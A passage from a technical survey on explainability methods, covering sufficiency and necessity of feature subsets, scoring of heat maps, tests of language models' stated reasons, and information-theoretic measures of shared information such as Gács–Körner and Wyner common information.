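PNS = P(keeping S preserves the output, and removing S changes it)

where the randomness comes from the replacement values. Dividing by the probability that keeping S preserves the output gives the probability of necessity. If keeping S preserves the output in 90% of cases and both conditions hold in 72%, the probability of necessity is 0.8.

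Ma and colleagues found this quantity too expensive to optimise directly for time series. Altering the raw values is also risky, because it can produce series that could never occur. Their method, TimePNS, instead has two stages:

1. One network learns a mask that keeps few values while preserving the classifier's prediction. Another learns a set of hidden factors behind the series and how they influence one another, both immediately and over time.
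2. TimePNS alters one hidden factor at a time, works out the effect on the others, converts the result back into a series, and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. These falls train a gate that shifts the mask towards the factors that matter most.

Ma and colleagues tested TimePNS on three artificial datasets with planted signals. It scored 0.746, 0.919 and 0.857 on a measure that combines precision and recall (maximum 1), while the best other method on each dataset scored 0.688, 0.896 and 0.832. TimePNS had the highest precision on the first and third datasets. TimeX++, a method that looks only for sufficiency, had higher precision on the second and higher recall on all three.

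An experiment on real data compared the methods where they disagreed. It took the quarter of the values that each method rated highest and replaced those that only one method had chosen. In five of six comparisons with TimeX++ and its predecessor TimeX, replacing the values that only TimePNS had chosen had the larger effect on the classifier.

TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each selected half of the values in one recording from an epilepsy dataset, and each half was enough to preserve the classifier's prediction. Removing the half that TimeX chose lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The prediction therefore didn't depend on keeping TimeX's half, but the classifier may still have used it, because a classifier that accepts either of two patterns would also be unaffected by the loss of one.

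Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, apply the same idea to ranges of values, such as incomes above a certain level. They score a range by multiplying the share of inputs inside it that get a given output by the share of inputs outside it that do not. If a lender's model approves 90% of applicants above the income level and refuses 80% of those below it, the score is 0.72.

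### Scoring and training heat maps

For images, *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* combines sufficiency, necessity and size in one score, called Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI). A threshold divides a heat map into marked and unmarked pixels. The score is

MSI = ½ [ (A_marked − A_unmarked) + (C_show − C_hide) ] − share of pixels marked

A_marked and A_unmarked are the classifier's accuracy when it sees only the marked or only the unmarked pixels. C_show is its average accuracy as the marked pixels appear in order of importance, and C_hide is its average accuracy as they disappear in the same order, with the unmarked pixels already hidden. A_unmarked tests whether the marked pixels are necessary, so a heat map loses points if the classifier does well without them.

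The paper shows the effect of the size penalty with two heat maps for the same image of a digit, one marking 25% of the pixels and the other 89%. The two maps scored almost identically on standard tests that insert or delete pixels, but their MSI scores were 0.617 and −0.019, respectively.

LAX, the paper's masking network described earlier, explains a trained classifier without changing it. Its training objective includes penalties for wrong predictions from the masked image and for heat maps that spread importance widely. The objective does not penalise correct predictions from the unmarked pixels, so LAX is trained for sufficiency and compactness but not for necessity, which is used only in evaluation.

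With a convolutional network, LAX had the highest MSI on all three image datasets: 0.582 against 0.128 for the next best method on digits, 0.180 against −0.019 on birds, and 0.007 against −0.206 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. But its lead on CIFAR-10 came only from marking less of the image, 34% compared with 60% for the established method Grad-CAM. Before the size penalty, Grad-CAM scored 0.374 and LAX 0.345. Deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM rated highest also reduced the classifier's accuracy more than deleting those that LAX rated highest.

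### Testing the reasons that language models give

A language model that explains an answer often names parts of its input, and researchers can test those parts in the same way. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave two tasks to eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. In the first, the model chose one of 13 financial advisers for a client described by 18 features. In the second, it rated the risk of a prompt that contained three or four kinds of risky content. Each task had 100 artificial inputs. The model also had to list, in order, the three features that had most influenced its answer.

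Pawar and colleagues then scored each feature for necessity and sufficiency. The necessity score is how often the answer changed when they altered or deleted only that feature. The sufficiency score is how often the answer stayed the same when they kept that feature and removed the other changeable ones. The table gives averages over the eight configurations.

| Result | Choice of adviser | Rating of risk |
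|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed feature beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed feature beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated reasons are thus informative but unreliable. For the adviser task, the last two rows make them look worse than they are, because those rows compare the best of 15 unnamed features with the worst of three named ones. On average, the three named features had slightly higher necessity scores than the three strongest unnamed ones (0.584 versus 0.561).

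More reasoning improved the choice of features by one of the two measures. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out a feature with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of its adviser choices, compared with 40% at its highest reasoning setting. In the risk task, the models named attempts to bypass safeguards more often than any other category, although harmful requests had the strongest effect on the ratings by both measures.

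### Identifying a state without explaining it

A related argument concerns explanations written as text. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, describe a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. One language model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original activation.

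Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that recovering an activation from its description shows only that the description picks out the right activation. They imagine a description with two parts, first that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to recover the activation. The second is a claim about what the activation does, and a false claim would score just as well if it led to the same reconstruction.

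The Anthropic researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But all of these claims were about the text the model had read, not the role of the activation, so the tests don't settle whether keeping information is enough to explain. Šekrst and Geld prefer to test claims about an activation's role by intervention. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, then replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which confirmed what the Texas feature did.

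Only part of this argument applies to subsets of an input, because a patch of fur is not a claim and so can't be false as a sentence can. However, the round trip tests sufficiency with the activation as the reference, and sufficiency has the same limitation in both cases. Replacing an explanation with any code that preserves its distinctions doesn't change the mutual information. Descriptions that consistently swapped "soften" and "sharpen" would carry the same information about the activation, just as X₂ carries the same information about the output as X₁ does. The argument also applies to anyone who shows the patch of fur and adds that the model answered "dog" because of it, since sufficiency does not test that claim about how the model works.

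### Whether an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation of one output can reveal about a model's other outputs. They start from all the functions a user thinks the model might be. Learning the output for one input rules out some of these, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it rules out a combination of outputs that was still possible given the first output alone.

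One of the methods they study, *anchors*, gives a rule such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments" and the rule's precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label. This is a form of the probabilistic sufficiency described earlier, with ranges in place of exact values. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, a rule with a precision between 0 and 1 is uninformative, because a deep enough tree can match that precision while giving any finite sample of inputs any labels. It can put each sampled input in its own tiny region and adjust the labels elsewhere to reach the stated precision. A precision of exactly 1 is informative because it fixes the label of every input that satisfies the rule. A lower precision is also informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

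Requiring necessity as well does not avoid this problem. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP, which combines a model's average outputs when different subsets of features keep their values and independent random values replace the rest. The tests of sufficiency and necessity above use the same averages. With continuous features, these averages depend only on the model's overall mean output and its outputs for inputs that share an exact feature value with the explained input. A random sample almost never contains such inputs, so a tree of unlimited depth can pass or fail the tests regardless of its outputs on the sample.

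This definition of informativeness is demanding because it counts the possibilities an explanation excludes, regardless of how probable they are. Someone who knows a rule with 95% precision will be right 95% of the time when predicting the label of a random applicant who satisfies it. But without a limit on the model's complexity, the rule guarantees nothing about any particular applicant except the one it explains.

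### Redundancy and the purpose of an explanation

Defenders of sufficiency reply that necessity tests can miss features the model uses. If a model computes X₁ OR X₂ and both are 1, removing either one doesn't change the output, although together they determine it. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* raises this objection to deletion tests, which implicitly assume that each prediction has only one correct explanation. Tests that alter one feature at a time, like those of Pawar and colleagues, are especially likely to miss such features. Removing groups of features can solve the problem, but a necessary subset then has to include every duplicate, which makes the explanation longer.

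They can also reply that not everyone needs to know what the model depends on. Šekrst and Geld accept that exploratory work may need only a known error rate and a clear separation between what a description identifies and what it claims. Günther and colleagues consider uninformative explanations less of a problem for exploring data or debugging code than for legal or safety-critical decisions. A hospital that wants to predict a model's alarms from fewer measurements can use X₂ as well as X₁, and should prefer X₂ if it is cheaper to measure. This works only while the two measurements agree, which the hospital can check on new patients without knowing which measurement the model uses.

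## Whether a subset holding exactly the shared information exists and is unique

If a hospital can predict a model's alarms equally well from either of two measurements, it has at least two minimal sufficient explanations. However, an explanation that holds exactly the shared information may not exist.

### A noisy bit

Every input with finitely many features has a minimal sufficient explanation, but a shared-only explanation can fail to exist even when the input is a single bit.

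Let X₁ be a fair bit and the only feature, and let R be a copy of it that has a 10% chance of being wrong. The two share 0.531 bits, but no subset holds exactly that information. The empty subset shares nothing with R. The subset {1} shares all 0.531 bits, but its entropy is 1 bit, so it also holds 0.469 bits that it doesn't share with R. Allowing any function of the input, as statisticians do, would not help, because a function of one bit either is constant or just relabels the bit.

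The mutual information between two variables "does not itself correspond to a random variable", according to *(Stumbling Blocks) On the Road to Understanding Multivariate Information Theory*, in the documentation of the information theory software package dit. Saying that "they share 0.531 bits" therefore does not mean that someone could separate those bits from the rest.

### The largest variable that both sides can compute

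In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner asked what two variables have in common in the strictest sense. Their **common information** is the entropy of the richest variable W that one can compute from either side alone:

K(X;R) = max H(W), where W = f(X) = g(R)

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates this with two camera systems that label the vehicles and people at a road junction. One system uses the label "car" where the other uses "sedan" or "SUV". Neither label set translates fully into the other, but each system's label determines whether the object is a light vehicle, a heavy vehicle or a person. That coarser label is the *common part* of the two.

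To find the common part, one can draw a graph with a dot for every value of X and every value of R, connecting two dots if those values can occur together. If x can occur with both r and r′, then g(r) and g(r′) must both equal f(x). The same holds along any chain of connections, so W must be constant on each connected piece of the graph. The name of the piece can be computed from X alone or from R alone, so it is the most informative possible W. The common part is therefore unique, apart from the choice of names.

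For the noisy bit, every value of X₁ can occur with every value of R, so the graph has one piece. W is therefore constant, and the common information is zero.

The common information K(X;R) never exceeds the mutual information I(X;R). Karakasis and Saad show that the two are equal exactly when X and R are independent given the common part. A shared-only explanation X_S is part of the input X, and the reference R determines it, so it can be computed from either one and H(X_S) is at most K(X;R). It also satisfies H(X_S) = I(X;R), so it can exist only if the common information equals the mutual information. In that case, X_S must be the common part, expressed as a subset of the features.

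A small change to the variables can break the equality. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* computes both quantities for a fair bit and a copy of it that is replaced, with a small probability, by an independent fair bit. The last column below adds what is left over if X₁ is the explanation.

| Chance of replacement | Common information, bits | Mutual information, bits | Leftover H(X₁\|R), bits |
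|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.286 |

The common information depends only on which combinations are possible, so a 1% chance of noise reduces it to zero. The superfluous information grows gradually with the noise. At 1% noise, a user who accepts 0.045 superfluous bits loses little, while a user who requires an explanation containing only shared information gets nothing.

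Whether noise is a problem depends on the reference. If the reference is the output of a deterministic classifier, it is a function of the input, so the output is itself the common part, and the common information equals the mutual information. Even then, probably no group of pixels matches the common part. A region around a dog's head may determine the label "dog", but it also contains details that the label does not determine. If the reference is a set of examples, the common information can be zero. In the earlier case, where each reference photograph shows the same animal as the input with a probability of 89%, adding photographs raised the mutual information from 0.5 to 0.84 bits, but the common information is zero for any number of them.

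### What it takes to account for the dependence

In 1975, Aaron Wyner addressed the same question by looking for the simplest variable W that accounts for all the dependence between X and R, so that they are independent once W is known. His measure is the smallest possible I(X,R;W) for such a W.

For the noisy bit, the simplest such W is a hidden fair bit. X₁ and R are separate noisy copies of it, each wrong 5.3% of the time, so they disagree 10% of the time, as required. This W carries 0.873 bits about the pair, which is the amount needed to explain why X₁ and R agree. They share 0.531 bits on average, and 0 bits can be jointly extracted from them.

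Jointly Gaussian variables give the same ordering. At a correlation of 0.8, the Gács–Körner common information is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.74 bits, and the Wyner common information is 1.58 bits. Karakasis and Saad point out that the Gács–Körner common information of such a pair stays at zero however large the mutual information becomes, unless the correlation is perfect.

The three measures agree only if some variable can be computed from each of the two variables alone and accounts for all their dependence. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* concludes that the thing two variables share "does not, in general, exist". "The shared part" of a photograph and its references therefore usually refers to an amount of information, not to any particular content. A minimal sufficient explanation is then the smallest one that contains the shared information, and it contains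 other information as well.

A variable holding exactly the shared information may not exist even if small errors are allowed. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* considers variables that fully account for the dependence between two bell-curve measurements. At a correlation of 0.8, at least 0.42 bits of any such variable remain unknown to someone who has seen only a particular one of the two measurements. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. To see where the half bit comes from, suppose two people each roll the same loaded die many times. The die's bias fully explains why their results resemble each other, but neither person knows the bias exactly. Seeing the other person's equally long run would halve the variance of their estimate, which reduces their uncertainty about the bias by half a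 bit regardless of how long the runs are.

### Whether a largest nearly shared variable exists

John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two agents with different models of the world can translate each other's concepts. They call a variable Γ a *redund* over two variables X₁ and X₂, such as an input and its reference, if each alone provides all the information about Γ that the pair does. A redund Ω is *maximal* if it contains all the information about the pair that any other redund contains. If such an Ω also existed in noisy cases, it would be a natural candidate for "the shared part".

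Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, prove that a maximal redund exists when the conditions hold exactly. Their proof uses the graph described above. Any redund has the same distribution throughout a connected piece, so it reveals nothing about the pair beyond which piece the pair is in.

The noisy case allows each condition an error of ε bits:

I(X₁;Γ|X₂) ≤ ε and I(X₂;Γ|X₁) ≤ ε

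Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that some Ω always meets the corresponding conditions with reasonable errors, ideally a small constant multiple of ε. In the exact case, one could also build Ω by combining all the redunds into one long list, but in the noisy case the items' errors can add up.

Grisha Pochuev used this in a counterexample he posted in reply to Wentworth and Lorell. Let X₁ be a random string of n bits, and let X₂ be a copy of it, except that with probability ε the whole copy is blank. Each bit is then a redund with an error of ε, because X₂ lacks it with probability ε. Ω has to retain nearly all of them. If it retains them even when the copy is blank, it contains information that X₂ lacks, and the error is about nε. For a string of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.01, this comes to 10 bits. Because the error grows with n, no constant multiple of ε can bound it for strings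 of every length.

Setting Ω equal to X₂, which is blank whenever the copy is blank, would avoid the problem with the long string. But Ω would then indicate whether the copy failed, which can't be determined from X₁. The error is the entropy of that event, which is 0.08 bits for ε = 0.01, or eight times ε. For ε of one in a million, it is about 21 times ε, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. The counterexample therefore rules out the bound that Wentworth and Lorell hoped for, but it is compatible with a weaker bound that shrinks more slowly than ε.

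A related theorem concerns variables that can nearly be computed from either variable in a pair alone and that also nearly account for the dependence between the two. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, proved that if a variable with some randomness of its own meets these conditions with a given total error, then a deterministic function of the pair meets them with at most C times that error, where C is a constant. An earlier proof by Wentworth and Lorell, with a constant of 9, was wrong. The new proof was produced with the help of language models and checked by the proof assistant Lean. It gave C = 1771, which later contributors reduced to 96. Another contributor showed that C cannot be below 1.948.

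For a feature subset, the total error in this theorem is the information about R that the subset lacks plus the leftover entropy H(X_S|R), and it is zero exactly when the subset is a shared-only explanation. But the theorem guarantees a function of the input and the reference together, which need not be a feature subset. The bound is also uninformative unless the original error is tiny. A constant has a total error of I(X;R), so if the input and the reference share 1 bit, a constant already meets the bound whenever the original error is above 1/96 of a bit.

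### Same information in different places

A shared-only explanation may exist without being unique. In the four-bit photograph, where X₁ and X₂ are always equal, {1} and {2} are both shared-only explanations. Any two shared-only explanations still contain the same information, because each is the common part up to a renaming of its values, so they determine each other.

Minimal sufficient explanations that have a leftover may not be unique even in this sense. Suppose a dog's ear and its tail each show the breed, and each also shows one bit of its own unrelated detail, such as the light falling on it. Either patch is sufficient and has a leftover of 1 bit, but the ear does not determine the tail. Minimal sufficient subsets can therefore encode different information, unlike minimal sufficient statistics, which always encode the same information.

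### When there is only one answer

A sufficient subset with no removable feature is also called a **Markov boundary**, a term from Judea Pearl's work in the 1980s. By a standard theorem, the Markov boundary is unique if every combination of feature values has positive probability.

For the proof, let S and T be two sufficient subsets, and let x and x′ be two inputs that agree on the features S and T have in common.

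1. Build a third input, z, that matches x on S and x′ on T. This is possible because x and x′ agree wherever S and T overlap.
2. Since S is sufficient, and x and z agree on S, they imply the same probabilities for R.
3. Since T is sufficient, and z and x′ agree on T, they also imply the same probabilities for R.

So x and x′ imply the same probabilities, and the overlap of S and T is therefore sufficient by itself. If neither S nor T has a removable feature, both equal the overlap, so they are the same subset.

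The Markov boundary therefore lies inside every sufficient subset, so it has the fewest features and the least information of any of them. This means the three senses of "minimal" described earlier pick out the same subset, apart from features that never vary. They picked out different subsets in the example with the four codes for a dog's breed only because some codes repeated parts of others, which makes many combinations of codes impossible.

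The condition is needed for step 1, where z has to be an input that can occur. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal, an input that takes X₁ from one photograph and X₂ from another may be impossible. Photographs contain many such constraints. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same values, and an animal with a dog's left ear also has a dog's right ear. In text, grammar and spelling make most sequences of words or letters extremely rare, and a film review that calls the plot "dull" will probably criticise something else too.

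The theorem does apply if camera noise or typing errors give every combination some tiny probability, but data can hardly confirm the unique answer it then gives. Suppose X₁ and X₂ differ in one photograph in a million, and R = X₁. The only Markov boundary is {1}, but {2} lacks just 0.00002 bits of the information about R, and a thousand photographs would almost certainly include none in which X₁ and X₂ differ.

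The unique subset can also be large. If every combination of pixels is possible and R is the output of a deterministic network, a fixed subset is sufficient only if it includes every pixel that can change the output. For most image networks, that is probably nearly the whole image. Explanations of single inputs are shorter, but the theorem does not apply to them. In the earlier OR example, {1} and {2} each guarantee the output for the input (1,1), even though all four combinations occur.

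### Features that are worthless alone

Suppose a model reports whether two shirts in a photograph differ in colour, and each shirt is black or white with equal probability, independently of the other. If the bits X₁ and X₂ encode the shirts' colours, the output is R = X₁ XOR X₂, which is 1 when the colours differ. Seeing one shirt leaves the chance of a difference at one half, so I(X₁;R) and I(X₂;R) are both zero. Both shirts together determine R, so I(X₁,X₂;R) is 1 bit. Banerjee (2014), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, describes the general pattern, in which any two of the three variables are independent but together determine the third.

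A method that ranks features by how informative each is alone would put both shirts last. Suppose a third feature matches the output 60% of the time, perhaps because the model's users tend to photograph mismatched pairs outdoors. It carries 0.03 bits and ranks first. If the explanation may have two features, the method picks this one and one of the shirts. Together they still carry only 0.03 bits, while the two shirts carry 1 bit. Greedy addition fails in the same way. Greedy deletion works here because removing either shirt makes the set insufficient, while removing the third feature does not.

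The shirts also separate existence from uniqueness:

| Example | Common information, bits | Mutual information, bits | Sufficient subsets with the smallest leftover | Their leftover, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R is a noisy copy of X₁ | 0 | 0.531 | {1} | 0.469 |
| R = X₁ = X₂ | 1 | 1 | {1}, {2}, {1, 2} | 0 |
| R = X₁ XOR X₂ | 1 | 1 | {1, 2} | 1 |

In the last row, the common part exists and carries the full bit. It is the answer to "do the shirts differ?", which can be computed from the photograph. But every part of the photograph that shows this answer also shows the colour of the shirts, so the minimal sufficient explanation is unique but contains an extra bit. Noise can therefore prevent an explanation from holding only the shared information by leaving no common part. Requiring explanations to consist of whole features can prevent this even without noise.

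### Several sufficient regions in one photograph

Trained image networks often have several separate regions to choose from. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, count them by a greedy search:

1. Divide the image into 16 segments.
2. Replace the segment that matters least to the network's score with the average of the training images, and keep it hidden if the predicted class stays the same.
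3. Divide what is left into 16 new segments and repeat until hiding the least important segment would change the prediction. The visible part is one sufficient region.
4. Hide that region in the original image. If the network still predicts the same class from the rest, look for another region there.

In one photograph of a cat, the search found six non-overlapping regions, each enough for the ResNet-101 network to predict "Egyptian cat". The regions showed features such as the right eye with the stripes on the face, the left ear, and the stripes on the body. When all six were hidden, the network predicted a kind of butterfly. Other cat photographs had three to six such regions, and the same features recurred even though the search treated each photograph separately.

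The number of regions is related to how often the network is right. Kawano and colleagues ran the search on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

| Sufficient regions found | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% |
| 2 | 80.8% |
| 3 | 86.5% |
| 5 | 90.5% |
| 10 or more | 93.7% |

Among images the network classified as pizza, those with more than five regions were mostly typical pizzas with tomato sauce, cheese and toppings. Those with one region tended to lack sauce or toppings, and some were not pizzas at all. Across networks, the average number of regions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy.

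These counts are estimates, since a coarser division yields fewer, larger regions. They also include only regions that don't overlap. If any two of four patches were enough for a prediction, there would be six sufficient pairs, but the search could report at most two of them. A region counts as sufficient if it preserves the predicted class against one particular grey background, which is a weaker condition than keeping all the information about the output.

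Methods that return one sufficient region don't show the user the others. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches for a minimal set of a network's internal units instead of pixels, and draws the chosen units as a heat map. It uses a procedure from software testing called delta debugging, which hides a group of units and discards the group if the prediction stays the same. When it can't discard any group, it tries smaller ones. At the end, hiding any single remaining unit changes the prediction. If several such sets exist, the method returns one of them. For example, if either unit 1 or unit 8 of eight interacting units is enough alone, the procedure discards the first half and ends with unit 8. Numbering the units in reverse would have left the other unit instead.

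On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's heat maps overlapped 45% more with the areas radiologists had marked than the best competing method's did. Khadka and colleagues count its compact, single-region explanations as an advantage, and they are one for a reader who wants a single clear reason. But if the left ear of the six-region cat were hidden, the network would still predict "Egyptian cat", because five other regions support that label. Someone shown only the left ear as the explanation might expect the label to change.

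Reporting only one region can also make correct methods seem to contradict each other. Kawano and colleagues applied five popular explanation methods to the same cat, and some highlighted the eyes, others the nose or the ears. They suggest that the methods may disagree because the prediction rests on several regions at once. The omission is more serious when a missing region should not be enough for the prediction. If a network can recognise pneumonia from either the lungs or a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a method that returns only the lungs does not show that the label would also have been enough. Whether the network actually relies on the label is a separate question.

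## When the most informative subset is the ground-truth explanation

Even when a search returns a single most informative subset, that subset can be wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on the ground truth, a term researchers use for three different things: the features someone planted in the data, the features the model uses, and the features people marked.

### Planted, used and marked features

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish between the features that determined the label when the data were generated and the features that influence the model's prediction. If the second set is the ground truth, an explanation is right when it identifies whatever the model relies on, even a spurious correlation. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, similarly distinguishes a *faithful*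 explanation, which describes how the model reached its answer, from a *correct* one, which gives a sound argument for the answer. Features that people mark are evidence about whether an explanation is correct in this sense.

All three can differ in a single example. Suppose a program generates pictures of birds. It flips a coin to choose the label, "waterbird" or "landbird", and always draws a matching beak. It also draws a matching background (lake or forest) in 95% of pictures and matching feet (webbed or clawed) in 90%, independently of each other. A network trained on these pictures uses only the background, perhaps because the beak covers so few pixels. People who mark the evidence for the label choose the feet, because they recognise waterbirds by their feet.

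| Feature | Whose ground truth | Bits about the label | Bits about the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | Planted | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Background | Used by the network | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Feet | Marked by people | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The beak is the single feature most informative about the label, while the background is the most informative about the network's output. The feet are not the most informative about either. A benchmark that treated the beak as the right explanation of this network would penalise a method for correctly reporting the background.

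### When the criterion recovers the true subset

Let G be the list of true features and k the number of features in it. Suppose the reference depends on the input only through these features, so that the rest of the input adds nothing about R once X_G is known:

I(X;R|X_G) = 0

By the conditional form of the definition, G is then sufficient, so it attains the maximum of I(X_S;R).

This step requires the same subset for every input, because a selector that chooses features separately for each input can encode the output in its choice.

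G attains the maximum, but other subsets may attain it too. G is the only maximiser over subsets of size k if no other subset with k or fewer features is sufficient. Every other subset of k features then lacks some of the information about R, so maximising I(X_S;R) returns only G. By the theorem on Markov boundaries, this condition holds if every combination of feature values can occur and G has no removable feature.

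The conclusion also requires exact values of the mutual information and a search that compares all subsets of size k. If the search uses estimates that are each off by at most η bits, it still returns G as long as G's true mutual information exceeds that of every other subset of size k by more than 2η bits.

Finding G also requires the right subset size k, which the user sets in *Learning to Explain*. If k is too large, all subsets of that size that contain G tie for the maximum. If k is too small, the most informative subset can lie entirely outside G. In the earlier example of the two shirts, a search for one feature returns the third feature, which only tends to match the output.

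Whether the reference depends only on G varies with the meaning of ground truth:

| True features | Reference is the recorded label | Reference is the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Holds if the label depends on them alone | Holds if the trained model uses nothing else |
| Used by the model | Not guaranteed | Holds for a deterministic model |
| Marked by people | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

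If the reference is a set of examples, the assumption concerns how someone chose those examples, which the next section discusses.

### Why a high score does not identify the true subset

The converse is false. A subset with I(X_S;R) = I(X;R) need not be G, because redundant features can carry the same information about R. In the four-bit photograph, {2} attains the maximum although G = {1}. Even a copy of X₁ that is wrong in 1% of inputs carries 0.92 of the 1 bit.

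Conversely, a subset can overlap almost completely with G and carry no information about R. For example, let R indicate whether an odd number of ten independent fair bits equal 1. G contains all ten bits, but any nine of them carry no information about R.

*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) objects to choosing text by maximum mutual information because the criterion selects whatever best predicts the output. Three parts of an input can all be highly correlated with the output even though only one is a plausible explanation.

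The converse can fail even if S is the only sufficient subset of its size or smaller, because the true subset, G, could be larger. In the example of the two shirts, suppose the third feature, X₃, always equals R, like an answer printed in the corner of the picture. Then {3} is the only sufficient subset with one feature, although the label comes from X₁ and X₂. To conclude that S = G, one also has to know that G is sufficient and has no more features than S. Comparing subsets can't establish either fact, so one has to know how the data or the model works.

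### Two right answers for one prediction

Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle which features are the right explanation. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simple model that scores film reviews. The model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these.

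They compare two types of explanation. A minimal sufficient subset here is a set of words that gives the same score when the other words are removed, and that contains no smaller set with that score. The *Shapley value* of a word, an idea from game theory, is the average change in the score from adding that word, over all orders in which the words could be added.

| Review | Score | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subset |
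|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | nice 0.4, good 0.3 | {nice} |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | good 0.417, nice 0.367, very 0.116 | {very, good} |

In the first review, "nice" raises the score by 0.7 when added first and by 0.1 when added after "good", for an average of 0.4. "Good" raises the score by 0.6 when added first and by nothing when added after "nice", for an average of 0.3. In the second review, "nice" has about three times the Shapley value of "very", but it is not in the minimal sufficient subset.

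Both answers are accurate. The subset describes what determines the score of the review as written, while the Shapley values also reflect how the model would score the review with parts missing. When sufficiency is averaged over reviews, a fixed subset has to include all three phrases, because each decides the score of some review.

Sometimes neither type of explanation describes the model well. Another of the paper's models adds up the scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. A review praises the appearance (1) and the smell (0.6) but criticises the taste (−0.6), so the total is 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {amazing, appearance}, which doesn't show that the smell and taste scores cancelled out. The Shapley values show that these aspects mattered, but they give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats all aspects equally.

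L2X aims to find sufficient subsets, and its synthetic tests compared it with Shapley methods, among others. Camburu and colleagues found that the sufficient-subset and Shapley ground truths happen to coincide on those datasets. On data where they differ, a method could lose such a comparison only because it was designed to find the type of explanation not used as ground truth.

### Recovering which signals carry a factor

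*Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) also gives a recovery theorem for planted features, but its method does not search for a sufficient subset. The paper considers recordings of many signals, such as the activity of neurons, that depend on a few underlying factors, such as an animal's position and speed. The ground-truth attribution map has a row for each signal and a column for each factor, and an entry is non-zero if the factor influences the signal.

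The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Groups of factors change independently of one another, given their previous values. The probability of each change follows a particular form, based on a distance or an inner product between the old and new values.
- The factors determine the signals, and different factor values always produce different signals.
- A differentiable encoder minimises the training objective in the limit of infinitely many samples.

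Their method, xCEBRA, has three steps:

1. It trains an encoder contrastively, using pairs of time points linked by a recorded behaviour or by being adjacent in time.
2. It adds a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each signal.
3. It computes the pseudo-inverse of the Jacobian, which estimates how each signal responds to the factors, and counts entries above a threshold as connections.

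Suppose two neurons both have an activity equal to the animal's position. An encoder can recover the position from the first neuron, the second or their average. The corresponding Jacobians are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), with squared sizes of 1, 1 and 0.5, so the penalty is lowest for the average. The pseudo-inverse of (0.5, 0.5) is a column of two ones, which correctly connects both neurons to the position. Without the penalty, the encoder might use only the first neuron, and the map would then omit the second.

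Under the assumptions, the theorem guarantees recovery of which entries are zero, but not of how strong the connections are. The encoder can mix factors within a group, so the guarantee covers only whether a signal depends on the group as a whole. The map also differs from a minimal sufficient explanation because it includes both neurons, even though either one is sufficient to determine the position. The map also does not describe what some other trained model uses.

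Schneider and colleagues tested xCEBRA on ten synthetic datasets of 100,000 samples each, built to match the theorem's assumptions. The score was the probability that a real connection ranks above a non-existent one, so guessing would give 50%. When behavioural data were available for the factor of interest, xCEBRA scored 98.2%, compared with 93.0% for the best alternative and 87.9% for xCEBRA without the penalty. For a factor with no such data, it scored 99.2%, compared with 84.2% without the penalty.

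The results on neural data are less decisive. In a simulation of 400 neurons in a moving animal, several combinations of methods reached 100%, so the test could not show which was best. With real recordings from rats, Schneider and colleagues used the scores to match neurons to known types, such as grid cells, which help represent position. Unlike the simulation, these recordings have no exact map of the true connections to check the result against.

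### Scores against planted regions

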